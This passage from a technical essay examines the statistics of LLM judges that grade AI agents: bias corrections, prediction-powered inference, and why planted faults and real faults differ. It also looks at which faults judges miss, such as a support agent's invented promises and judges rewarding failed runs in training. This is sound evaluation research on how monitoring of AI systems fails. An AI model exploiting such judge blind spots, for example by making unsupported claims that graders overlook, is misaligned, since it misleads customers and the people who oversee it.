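If her 200 conversations contain eight false alarms and one miss, the average is −7/200, or −3.5 points, and her estimate is 8.3% − 3.5% = 4.8%.

A tuned version, PPI++, controls how much the verdicts count:

$$\hat b = \bar y + \lambda\,(f - \bar v),$$

where $\bar y$ is the share of the labelled sample with a fault and $\bar v$ is the judge's flag rate on that same sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The tuned version picks the value with the smallest variance, about 0.45 for the shop.

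Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these estimators in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, in large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing. They also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no standard estimator is more precise in large samples than tuned prediction-powered inference. Their variance formulas give the following approximate margins of error for the shop, with labels on 200 randomly chosen conversations and verdicts on 1,000 others.

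| Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±2.4 points |

Two of the three ways of using the judge are worse than ignoring it. The tuned version can't do much worse than using the labels alone, since it gives a poor judge little weight.

The gap between the methods grows as the judge gets weaker. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned ones. Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They took a tenth of the votes as labels and used two judges whose $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide for the tuned version,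 35 to 44 for the ordinary one and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. Judges this weak seem to have added nothing, because the 41 to 49 labels in each comparison would alone give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula.

Prediction-powered inference requires a random labelled sample. Suppose the manager instead uses her balanced set of 100 faulty conversations, of which the judge misses ten, and 100 sound ones, of which it flags four. The average of label minus verdict is now +3.0 points, and her estimate rises to 11.3%, further from the truth than the raw flag rate. Rogan–Gladen still gives 5.0%, because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rate within each class. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation that kept the true rate in the evaluated data at 50% and varied it in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Of the estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen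 remained unbiased.

That robustness requires the judge to have the same error rate on faulty cases in both sets of data, and likewise on sound cases. Faulty examples that the manager found by searching for suspicious tool calls may not meet this condition. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a similar risk for online platforms, where error rates from a convenient validation set will make the correction wrong if the most widely seen or riskiest posts are also the hardest to judge. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and then combining the results, though every extra group needs its own labels.

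### Reusing error rates for another agent

Rogan–Gladen is attractive in practice because the manager can measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to new conversations every month, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a fresh labelled sample whenever the agent changes. She might therefore use old error rates to compare a new version of the agent with its predecessor.

Suppose the new version writes longer replies, and the judge mistakes more of their polite phrases for promises. Its specificity on the new version is 0.94, and its sensitivity is still 0.90. Both versions invent promises in 5% of conversations. The judge flags 10.2% of the new version's conversations, and correcting that figure with the old specificity of 0.96 gives (0.102 − 0.04)/0.86, or 7.2%. The manager would wrongly conclude that the update had made the agent worse.

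In general, reusing an old version's error rates adds a bias of

$$\frac{b_{\text{new}}\,(Se_{\text{new}}-Se_{\text{old}}) - (1-b_{\text{new}})(Sp_{\text{new}}-Sp_{\text{old}})}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

to the new version's rate. Dividing by $J$ magnifies the mismatch, so the two-point change in specificity adds 2.2 points with the shop's judge but would add 4.4 if $J$ were 0.43. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) analyses this problem for successive versions of agents. A raw comparison shrinks the true difference between two versions by the factor $J$ and adds the mismatch. The correction undoes the shrinkage but enlarges the mismatch. When the versions are nearly equal there is little shrinkage to undo, and the corrected comparison can be worse than the raw one.

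*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a severe example. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma 3 minus Qwen, in percentage points.

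| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared error rates, both judges favoured the wrong model by a large margin, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. When the same error rates are used for two agents, the specificity terms cancel in the subtraction, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by $J$. For Mistral Large that is −12.7/0.38, or about −33. Because $J$ is positive and below 1, a shared correction can't reverse a raw difference that favours the wrong agent and instead makes it larger.

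Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but produced intervals around 100 points wide, because $J$ for Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. Tuned prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size. Sharing labels doesn't let it avoid the problem either, because Fiedler shows that if only one model has labels, $\lambda$ must equal $1/J$ to remove the bias, and the estimator then becomes Rogan–Gladen.

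Reuse doesn't explain the whole failure. With Mistral Large as judge, the correction put Qwen's accuracy at 57.7% even with Qwen's own labels, but the true figure was 71.8%. A $J$ of 0.09 is also far below the shop's 0.86, and the judges were grading exam answers, not agents' tool calls. But Fiedler's results on mathematics questions show that sharing a correction between models isn't safe even with a better judge. $J$ was between 0.40 and 0.67 on those questions and didn't differ significantly between the models for either judge. The models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction gave differences of −8.9 and −5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

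Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, before trusting any corrected comparison. The manager would therefore have to label some of the new version's conversations to find out whether she can reuse the old error rates, which reduces the saving. If she has to label them anyway, she might as well choose them at random and use tuned prediction-powered inference.

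### Rankings and single verdicts

The evidence on rankings comes from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate Android phones. Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs on 289 tasks, and nine annotators labelled each run as a success or a failure. They then tested 30 judges, made by combining six judging methods with five models, and found accuracies from 76% to 91%. For the rankings, they counted each combination of an agent model and a source benchmark as a separate agent, which gave 24 agents. They ranked these by success rate, once using the human labels and once using each judge's verdicts. Some agents moved by as many as 13 places between the human ranking and a judge's ranking.

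The table shows three of the judges, with a failed run as the positive case. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge and the annotators ranked the agents in the same order.

| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average error in success rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 0.85 | 0.96 | 6.4 points | 0.97 |
| SPA-Bench method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 17.3 points | 0.92 |
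| AndroidArena method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 0.93 | 0.67 | 14.8 points | 0.69 |

The Qwen and Claude judges have almost the same accuracy and $J$, but the Qwen judge ranks the agents much better, despite larger errors in their success rates. If a judge's error rates were the same for every agent, its raw success rates would increase with the true ones, so it would rank the agents correctly apart from chance. The Claude judge's error rates therefore probably varied between agents, although with 19 to 67 runs per agent, chance must account for some of the ranking errors.

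A shared correction can't repair such a ranking, because it applies the same increasing formula to every agent's rate and so never reverses the order of two agents. It could bring the Qwen judge's success rates closer to the truth, but improving the Claude judge's order would require labels for each agent. A high $J$ still suggests that a judge will rank agents well. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it rises with $J$. Across the 30 judges, it had a correlation of 0.87 with how well a judge preserved the ranking, while the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that were right had a correlation of zero.

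Changing the model behind a judge also makes its measured error rates obsolete. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five judging methods from earlier benchmarks misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge model, 30 of 48 such errors were successes judged as failures, while with Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were failures judged as successes. A correction based on one model's errors could therefore move the success rate estimated with the other in the wrong direction.

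Correction adjusts the estimated rate but doesn't change individual verdicts. The manager may know that about 50 of her 1,000 conversations contain an unsupported promise, but her list of 83 flagged conversations is no more accurate than before. The corrected rate also doesn't help her find and contact the customers who received unsupported promises that the judge missed.

The same limit applies when verdicts serve as rewards in training. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with different sources of reward. Its best success rate on easy tasks was 54.6% with a rule-based checker, 45.4% with a GPT-5-mini judge and 39.9% with a Qwen judge. The checker had an advantage because it also scored the final test. But the judges had rewarded some failed runs during training, and correcting the average success rate calculated from their verdicts afterwards would not have undone those rewards.

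## Do results on constructed cases hold for real trajectories?

Any correction for a judge's errors depends on the cases used to measure them. If the manager measures them on conversations she has edited, she assumes that the judge judges her invented promises the same way as the agent's own. Supporters of constructed cases think this assumption is close enough to true to be useful, but supporters of human labels doubt it and want error rates from real trajectories.

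### One judge, two tests

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, tested the same judge on both constructed and real cases. In their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. Code checks the final figures and 19 other criteria. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge decides the remaining 109, such as whether the row labels are clear, or whether a single labelled date drives the whole timeline. The judge can open any range of cells and receives a reference solution.

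For each of the 109 criteria, the team adapted a reference solution into a clean workbook that clearly met the criterion. The task's author then edited that workbook by hand to break the criterion. The edit left no doubt about the correct verdict, but the judge had to inspect the workbook to reach that verdict. The judge read all 218 workbooks three times.

For the second test, finance experts graded 12 workbooks that four agents produced, and the team compared the experts' labels with the judge's verdicts. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

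| | Constructed workbooks | Agents' own workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Share that concern a violation | 50% | about 19% |
| Violations missed | 3.4% (11 of 327) | 11.1% (about 24 of 216) |
| False alarms | 0.31% (1 of 327) | 1.82% (about 17 of 936) |
| Misses per 100 verdicts | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| False alarms per 100 verdicts | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.4% |

The judge missed about three times as large a share of the violations in the agents' workbooks as in the constructed ones, but its accuracy fell by less than two points. Half of the constructed workbooks contained a violation, so the miss rate had half the weight in the accuracy figure. Violations were much rarer in the agents' workbooks, so the higher miss rate added only 0.4 errors per 100 verdicts. If half of the verdicts on the agents' workbooks had concerned violations, the judge's accuracy would have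 been 93.5%.

False alarms rose almost sixfold, but the multiple is very uncertain because the starting count was a single case. They account for most of the fall in accuracy, and they matter more than the misses when a fault is rare. If 5% of the shop's conversations contained an unsupported promise, a judge with the error rates from the constructed workbooks would have a precision of 94%. With the rates from the agents' workbooks, its precision would be 72%, so more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

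The rise in misses is probably not due to chance. If every verdict is independent, the 95% intervals for the miss rate are 1.9% to 5.9% and 7.6% to 16.0%, which do not overlap. The real uncertainty is greater, because three readings of the same workbook are not independent and the second rate comes from 12 workbooks.

### A pass mark that allows for the judge

Poeltl and colleagues built the judge's false alarms into the benchmark's pass mark. A judge that wrongly flags 1.82% of satisfied criteria will raise two false alarms, on average, over 109 criteria. If one violation were enough to fail, a perfect workbook would pass with a probability of only

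$$(1 - 0.0182)^{109} \approx 0.135.$$

The rule therefore requires correct final figures, which code checks, but allows a few violations of the other criteria. It allows one violation at the highest of four levels of importance, two at the second, three at the third and two at the lowest. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that a perfect workbook passes with probability 0.946, assuming that the judge's false alarms are independent and equally likely for every criterion.

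They used the false-alarm rate from the agents' workbooks. With the rate from the constructed workbooks, they would have estimated that a perfect workbook had about a 70% chance of passing even under a zero-tolerance rule. A team with only constructed cases might have accepted that stricter rule and then failed most perfect workbooks.

The tolerance also lets workbooks with genuine violations pass, and more pass because the judge misses violations. A workbook with two violations at the highest level should fail, but the judge will miss at least one of them about a fifth of the time. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat their pass rates, 16% for the best agent, as upper bounds on the share of acceptable workbooks.

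### What else differed between the tests

The difference between planted and real violations may not explain the whole gap. The judge checked one criterion in each constructed workbook, but every applicable criterion in each agent's workbook, giving an average of 96 verdicts in a single conversation. It may have missed more violations in the agents' workbooks because it had more criteria to check. Rerunning it on those workbooks one criterion at a time would show how much this matters.

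The team also refined the judge after early validation runs, changing which file contents it received and adding notes on criteria it tended to misread. The constructed workbooks therefore seem to have served partly as a development set, which would make the judge's score on them somewhat too high. Each workbook was also a lightly edited reference solution. If the judge could see that reference, as it can in normal grading, it could look for the one place where the two differed. An agent's workbook has its own layout and differs from the reference almost everywhere.

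The expert labels may also contain mistakes. If nine of the 216 labelled violations were not violations, and the judge had rightly cleared them, its true miss rate would be 15 of 207, or 7.2%. But it would take about 17 such mistakes to bring the rate down to 3.4%.

Another possible cause is the mix of violations, because the constructed test weights every criterion equally, while agents break some criteria much more often than others. In the published counts, the judge caught the planted violation in all three runs for 99 of the 109 criteria, in two runs for nine, and in one run for the remaining one. For the mix alone to produce a miss rate of 11.1%, about a third of the real violations would have to fall under those ten criteria. Three runs on one example per criterion are too few to rule this out, but it would be a large coincidence.

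### Why an agent's own faults can be harder to see

Real violations are probably harder to recognise than planted ones of the same criterion. Many agents add a cell to the workbook that should show "OK" only if every check has passed. In one workbook, the cell's formula counted checks that displayed "FAIL" but ignored any that displayed an error value, so the cell showed "OK" when a check was broken. Poeltl and colleagues found the same problem in dozens of workbooks. Someone planting a violation might remove the cell or break its formula, whereas the agents produced a cell that looks complete and usually works.

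A planted fault also tends to be one edit in an otherwise sound record, whereas an agent builds on its own mistakes. In one of the harder MBABench tasks, an expense left out on one day makes the cash balance wrong on every later day. Suppose the shop's agent opens the customer's toaster order instead of her kettle order at the second step. The eligibility check, the refund and the reply then follow from that order, and the reply matches the refund result. Only the order number shows that "your kettle refund is on its way" is unsupported. An edited reply, by contrast, conflicts with the steps around it. The refund errors that Mohammadi injected leave the authorised amount in the reply, a clue missing from his real agent's replies. A chain of errors can sometimes help the judge by leaving more traces, but those traces may all be consistent with one another.

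The mix of faults also changes as agents improve. Poeltl and colleagues sorted the workbooks with wrong final figures by cause. Among the agents built on Claude and GPT models, 85% of these failures came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement, and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. Code, not the judge, graded the workbooks, but the causes are still useful for deciding what a test set should contain. Changing a value or deleting a step imitates a building mistake well. It is much harder to edit a sound run so that the agent appears to have misunderstood the request from the start. A set of planted faults may therefore represent a strong agent's failures less well than a weak agent's.

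### Real cases from the wrong source

Human labels do not solve this problem if they come from a different kind of conversation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined four judges that researchers use to decide whether a model's answer to a harmful request is harmful. Such judges usually agree closely with people on fixed test sets. The paper collected more than 6,000 new human labels on answers from four models under five test conditions, and drew from them a set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful.

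On this set, many of the judges did little better than guessing. Under one condition, one judge was correct on 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. For a judge that produces scores, changing the cutoff did not help. The probability that it scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across conditions, where guessing would give 0.50. Accuracy also varied with the subject of the request. It averaged 70% on the 41 requests the judges handled best, but those requests were chosen after the results were known.

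Despite these figures, the judges may still be useful on ordinary answers. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals. If a judge correctly clears 900 refusals in a set of 1,000 answers but is right about only 55 of the other 100, its accuracy on the whole set is still 95.5%. The high agreement in earlier tests and the poor results here can therefore both be accurate.

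The human definition of harm may also have differed from the judges'. People counted an answer as harmful even if it complied only partly and with caveats, and a judge with a stricter definition of harm would mark some of those answers as harmless. The 20 combinations of model and condition averaged about 137 answers each, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about eight points. The evidence that accuracy was generally low is therefore stronger than the evidence for the gap between 45% and 58%.

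The result weakens the claim that any human-labelled set is better than a constructed one. For the shop, human labels on last year's agent may be a worse guide to the current agent than faults planted in the current agent's own conversations. Because of such mismatches, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes correcting a judge's results only where the labelled cases cover the trajectories being judged, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values. The proposal still needs to be tested on real agent evaluations.

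### What software testers found

Software engineers have planted bugs for about half a century to find out whether a program's tests would catch real ones. They make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a reversed comparison or a deleted statement. They call each copy a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated faults (mutants) resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. In MBABench, the hand-planted violations were apparently easier to detect than real ones, so tests on planted faults can either underestimate or overestimate how well real faults are detected. Only one of the programs in the 2005 study contained real faults, and a later replication on that program found a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting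 those faults.

Just, Jalali and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), with 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they isolated two versions of the program that differed only in the developers' fix. They also prepared pairs of test suites that differed in one test, so that only one suite caught the bug. If mutants are good substitutes for real bugs, the suite that catches the real bug should also detect more mutants.

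It did so for 262 of the 357 bugs (73%). Another 32 would have needed a stronger or new kind of mutation. Just and colleagues could find no suitable mutation for the remaining 63, most often because the developers had to correct or rewrite an algorithm. These bugs resemble an agent's misunderstanding of a request, since no small edit to a correct version reproduces the mistake.

Part of the agreement arose because some of the better suites also ran more of the program. The mutation score rose in 94% of pairs when the extra test ran additional code, and in 59% when it did not. Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically and found that those with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real bug. This held when they compared suites only on code that both ran.

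They conclude that mutants can stand in for real bugs when the purpose is to compare test suites. This doesn't mean that a suite which detects 90% of mutants will catch 90% of real bugs. By analogy, the manager could use edited conversations to choose between two versions of her prompt, but she shouldn't put the sensitivity she measures on them into the Rogan–Gladen formula. Even the comparison is less reliable for judges than for program tests. One prompt may win on edited conversations because it is better at spotting replies that conflict with the record, while another is better at following an agent's mistake through several steps.

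### What a failed constructed case shows

Supporters of constructed cases can accept all of this and still argue that a judge that misses an obvious planted fault is unlikely to catch a subtler real one. They would therefore use constructed cases to reject judges and real trajectories to estimate error rates.

*Catching One in Five* illustrates how useful such a rejection could be. In one batch of 100 generated conversations with a food-ordering agent, the automatic quality gate flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate was especially likely to miss faults that spanned several turns, such as an order confirmation that referred to a proposal three turns earlier.

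The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate ignored all three scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Testing the whole system with one planted cart error before launch could have revealed that the gate didn't use the judge's findings. A test of the judge alone could have missed this, because its notes often described the defect correctly.

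A judge's failure on a constructed case is less informative if the planted fault is unlike anything the agent does. For example, the manager might insert a courier promise into a long paragraph about descaling kettles, where the agent would never write one, and the judge might miss it. The case also needs a correct label, and one failure doesn't show that the judge can't detect the fault. For nine of the ten criteria where Poeltl and colleagues' judge missed a planted violation, it caught the same violation in the other two runs. If it had missed all ten of ten different planted violations of one criterion, the upper limit of the 95% interval for its sensitivity to such violations would be only 31%, which would be a good reason to reject it for that criterion.

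Passing constructed cases is much weaker evidence about a prompt than failing them. Poeltl and colleagues' judge caught nearly every planted violation but missed one in nine of the violations the agents committed on their own. The manager can therefore discard any prompt that fails clear, realistic cases before anyone labels conversations for it, but a prompt that passes still needs testing on real conversations.

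She can also make the constructed cases more realistic by borrowing from Just and colleagues, who paired each real bug with its repair. Instead of adding a courier promise to a sound conversation, she can take a conversation in which the agent invented one and delete the promise from a copy. The faulty version then contains a mistake the agent made itself and all the steps that led to it, and she can still use the pair to measure paired discrimination. Somebody has to search for the rare faults first, though, and the pairs will include only the kinds of fault that people have noticed.

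## What the judge is shown and what it is asked

Comparing a judge's verdicts on paired faulty and clean runs shows whether it detected the fault or would have flagged the run anyway. Mohammadi built his simulated support desk around such pairs. He also varied the instructions in the judge's prompt and how much of each run the judge could read.

### Six planted faults

The desk has seven tools. Three look up the customer, the order and the refund policy, and the others check eligibility, issue a refund, pass the case to a person and send the reply. The agent is a fixed script that does the three lookups, checks eligibility, refunds the authorised amount or passes the case on, and replies. A refund is due in a third of the cases, sometimes minus a restocking fee. In the rest, the script has to pass the case on, for example because the shop has already refunded the order. The refund tool pays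 out even if nobody has checked eligibility, as a real payments system would, so a run can break the procedure and still end with the right refund.

A program plants each fault by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the calls, so the tool results always fit the calls. It does this in six ways, 50 times each, which gives the 300 faulty runs among the 400 trajectories.

Two judges ran on Qwen2.5 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The reply-only judge was given the customer's request and the final reply, and was asked whether the reply resolved the request. The step-checking judge was given every thought, call and result, and was instructed to check each step against the procedure. Both prompts contained the procedure and a list of the six fault types. In the table, "paired" means paired discrimination, measured against the clean originals.

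| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only: flagged | Reply-only: paired | Step-checking: flagged | Step-checking: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
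| Stops early with a holding message | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

### Working out paired discrimination

Take the first fault, where the script looks up the order twice and never reads the policy. The reply-only judge flagged 17 of these 50 runs, so its sensitivity was 34%. But it also flagged the clean originals of the same 17 runs. If $b_{10}$ is the number of pairs in which the judge flagged only the faulty run, and $b_{01}$ the number in which it flagged only the clean one, then

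$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10}-b_{01}}{n} = \frac{0-0}{50} = 0.$$

The fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for both runs in each pair. If a judge sees only the request and the reply, its expected paired discrimination on such faults is zero, however capable the model is. This limit does not apply to a judge that can look up the order itself.

Early stops did change the reply, and the judge flagged all 50 of them. It also flagged 17 of the 50 originals, so its paired discrimination was 33/50 = 0.66. With invented promises, it flagged only the faulty run in ten pairs and only the clean run in two, for a paired discrimination of (10 − 2)/50 = 0.16. If the promise made no difference, each of those 12 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The judge therefore seems to have detected some of the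 promises, but far fewer than its 50% sensitivity suggests.

Rates for faults the judge couldn't see ranged from 34% to 76% because the faults occurred in different kinds of case. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean replies about expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. A faulty refund can only occur where a refund is due, so those faults were in cases the judge tended to flag anyway.

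Subtracting the judge's overall false-alarm rate wouldn't have solved this. The judge flagged 109 of the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged (54.5%) and 33% of all clean runs. The difference of 21.5 percentage points looks like modest skill at detecting faults that the judge had no way of seeing. The shop's manager could make the same mistake if she tested her prompt on faulty conversations that are mostly about refunds and sound conversations about other topics.

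Mohammadi also shows that sorting faults by their consequences doesn't remove the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to the wrong refund or left the case unresolved, and 45% of the others. The 84% overstates how well it detected these damaging faults, because 55 of its 105 flags on them were on runs whose replies hadn't changed. Its paired discrimination was 0.39 on the damaging faults and 0.05 on the others, and all of this discrimination came from early stops and invented promises.

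### How far to trust the perfect scores

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. This is strong evidence that the model could find these faults once it was shown the steps, but the test was easy. Every clean run followed the same six-step order, so any departure stood out, and a simple rule requiring that order also caught all 50 repeated lookups without flagging any clean runs. When Mohammadi applied the rule to runs in which a model played the agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that his main rule checker had passed.

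The prompt also described the planted faults closely. Its example of using the wrong tool was looking up the order a second time when the agent needed the refund policy, which is exactly the fault the program planted. A manager who writes both the prompt and the test cases can easily do the same. She should leave some kinds of planted fault out of the prompt's examples if she wants to know whether the judge can recognise faults it wasn't told about.

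The same step-checking prompt failed with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its sensitivity was 99% and its F1 score was 0.85, about what a judge would get by flagging every run when three quarters are faulty. Its paired discrimination was −0.01. Although its yes-or-no verdicts were uninformative, it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its answers did contain useful information about where the fault was. With one small model and one prompt, the experiment can't show whether the model was too weak or the prompt suited it badly.

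### Separating the view from the instruction

The two 14B judges were shown different material and asked different questions. In October, after publishing his predictions, Mohammadi ran all four combinations of material and question to separate the two effects. He included the clean original of every fault.

| Judge sees | Judge's task | Clean runs flagged (of 141) | Paired, reply unchanged | Paired, reply changed |
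|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 32 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 22 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 0 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The judge could detect faults that left the reply unchanged only if it was shown the agent's steps, whatever its instruction. The instruction then determined which of those faults it reported. When the judge was shown all the steps but asked to judge the reply, it flagged every refund that was unauthorised or made without an eligibility check, 32 of the 50 requests about invented products, and only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

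Those last two numbers may not be failures, because the judge's instructions were to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. Surprisingly, the judge flagged all the unchecked refunds, including 25 in which the customer received the right amount and an accurate reply. Such flags would be false alarms for the shop's question about promises. Even when the question is narrow, a judge may instead report other faults it finds in the record. The manager can test for this with runs that contain a serious fault but no unsupported promise.

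The October runs also showed, unintentionally, that updating the software that runs the model can change a judge's verdicts. Mohammadi had updated it since August but kept the model, the prompts and the zero temperature (a setting that minimises randomness) the same. The step-checking judge repeated 392 of its 400 verdicts, but the reply-only judge repeated only 289. The reply-only judge's sensitivity on faults that left the reply unchanged fell from a range of 34–76% to 20–26%, and it flagged 23 of the original 100 clean runs instead of 33. Its paired discrimination on those faults was zero both times. A shop that corrects its monthly figures with stored error rates would have to measure those rates again after such an update, even if the prompt and the model stayed the same.

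### The invented promises

The last planted fault is the one the shop cares about. The program took a correct reply and added one of four sentences that nothing in the tool results supported: a replacement was on its way, the agent had cancelled a subscription, the customer had received a €10 voucher as an apology, or a courier would collect the item the next morning.

The step-checking judge flagged the voucher all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences in only one of 42 runs. Its overall sensitivity of 18% is a poor summary because it depends mostly on how often the program happened to pick the voucher. A shop whose agent invents vouchers might have thought the judge was perfect, even though it would have given almost no protection against invented couriers.

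The judge could see all the evidence, and the procedure in its prompt required the agent to assert only what the tool results supported. In one run the reply claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and gave its verdict a confidence of 0.92. A keyword search of the judge's explanations for its 41 misses found that 39 mentioned the reply and 11 mentioned the invented claim and accepted it. Taking the majority of three verdicts didn't help, because the judge usually made the same mistake every time.

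Asking about the reply while showing all the steps raised paired discrimination only from 0.18 to 0.26, which could be chance. But the question in that prompt wasn't the shop's either. It was whether the answer promised something "the request cannot support", which directs the judge to the customer's message instead of the tool results. The procedure and the list of fault types mentioned the tool results, as one item among several. Neither prompt included an instruction to list each claim in the reply and name the result that supports it, as the shop's first draft does. Mohammadi didn't test a separate check of this kind, so his result is evidence against relying on a general procedure check to catch invented promises, but it doesn't show how well a dedicated promise judge would do.

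His rule checker missed all 50 invented promises because none of its eight rules checked the reply. Together, the rule checker and the step-checking judge would still have missed 41 of them.

### Faults the agent made itself

Mohammadi also used Qwen2.5 14B as the agent in 60 cases. The rule checker and an outcome check found 13 faulty runs, all early stops, though neither check could have detected an invented promise or a repeated lookup. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops (88%) in the same October session. With so few real faults, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 23% to 71%, but even the upper end is well below 88%.

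The planted stops were easier to recognise because they ended with the message "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which makes it clear that the case is unfinished. In the seven real stops that the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent an answer that read as if the case were resolved. The judge also ran on the same model as the agent, which may have made it more likely to accept the agent's mistakes.

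The reply-only judge flagged more of the 13 faults (11), but it may again have been reacting to the kind of case. Ten of the 13 faults were in cases where the shop had already refunded the order, and in August this judge flagged 10 of 16 clean replies to such cases. It also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the rule checker passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. The agent failed in every already-refunded case, so there is no sound run of that kind for comparison. To find out which of the 11 flags were detections, someone would have to complete each unfinished run correctly and give the judge the repaired version.

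All these results come from one simulated desk and two small models that are about two years old. The expected zero for faults outside the judge's view applies to any model, because it depends only on the input. The other figures could be very different with a current model. The runs were also short, usually six steps, while real agents often take many more.

### Events that are far apart

Length matters most when a fault consists of two events that look harmless separately. Suppose the shop's agent promises to waive a £5 return fee and then, 30 messages later, refunds £35 for a £40 kettle. The judge has to connect the two messages to find the fault. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested how well language models make such connections in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*.

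They generated artificial records in which each step mentions a random animal, shape, colour and number. Recognising an event, such as the appearance of an owl, is trivial, and because the attributes are random, a model can't guess what comes next from knowledge of the world. The simple rule required one event and then, at any later step, another:

$$\mathsf{F}(A \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,B),$$

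where $\mathsf{F}$ means "at some point from now on" and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step". The complex rule was a branching tree with 16 acceptable sequences of events. Half the records satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

In the first experiment, the distance between the events grew from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models started to get worse at about 10 steps and eventually did little better than guessing, while the largest models remained accurate. On the complex rule, the largest models got worse too. In the second experiment, each model judged between 1 and 20 rules at once. Smaller models got worse as simple rules were added, and with complex rules the largest models got worse too. Adding irrelevant items to every step had the same effect. Rewording the rule more precisely, or adding the formula, didn't reliably help.

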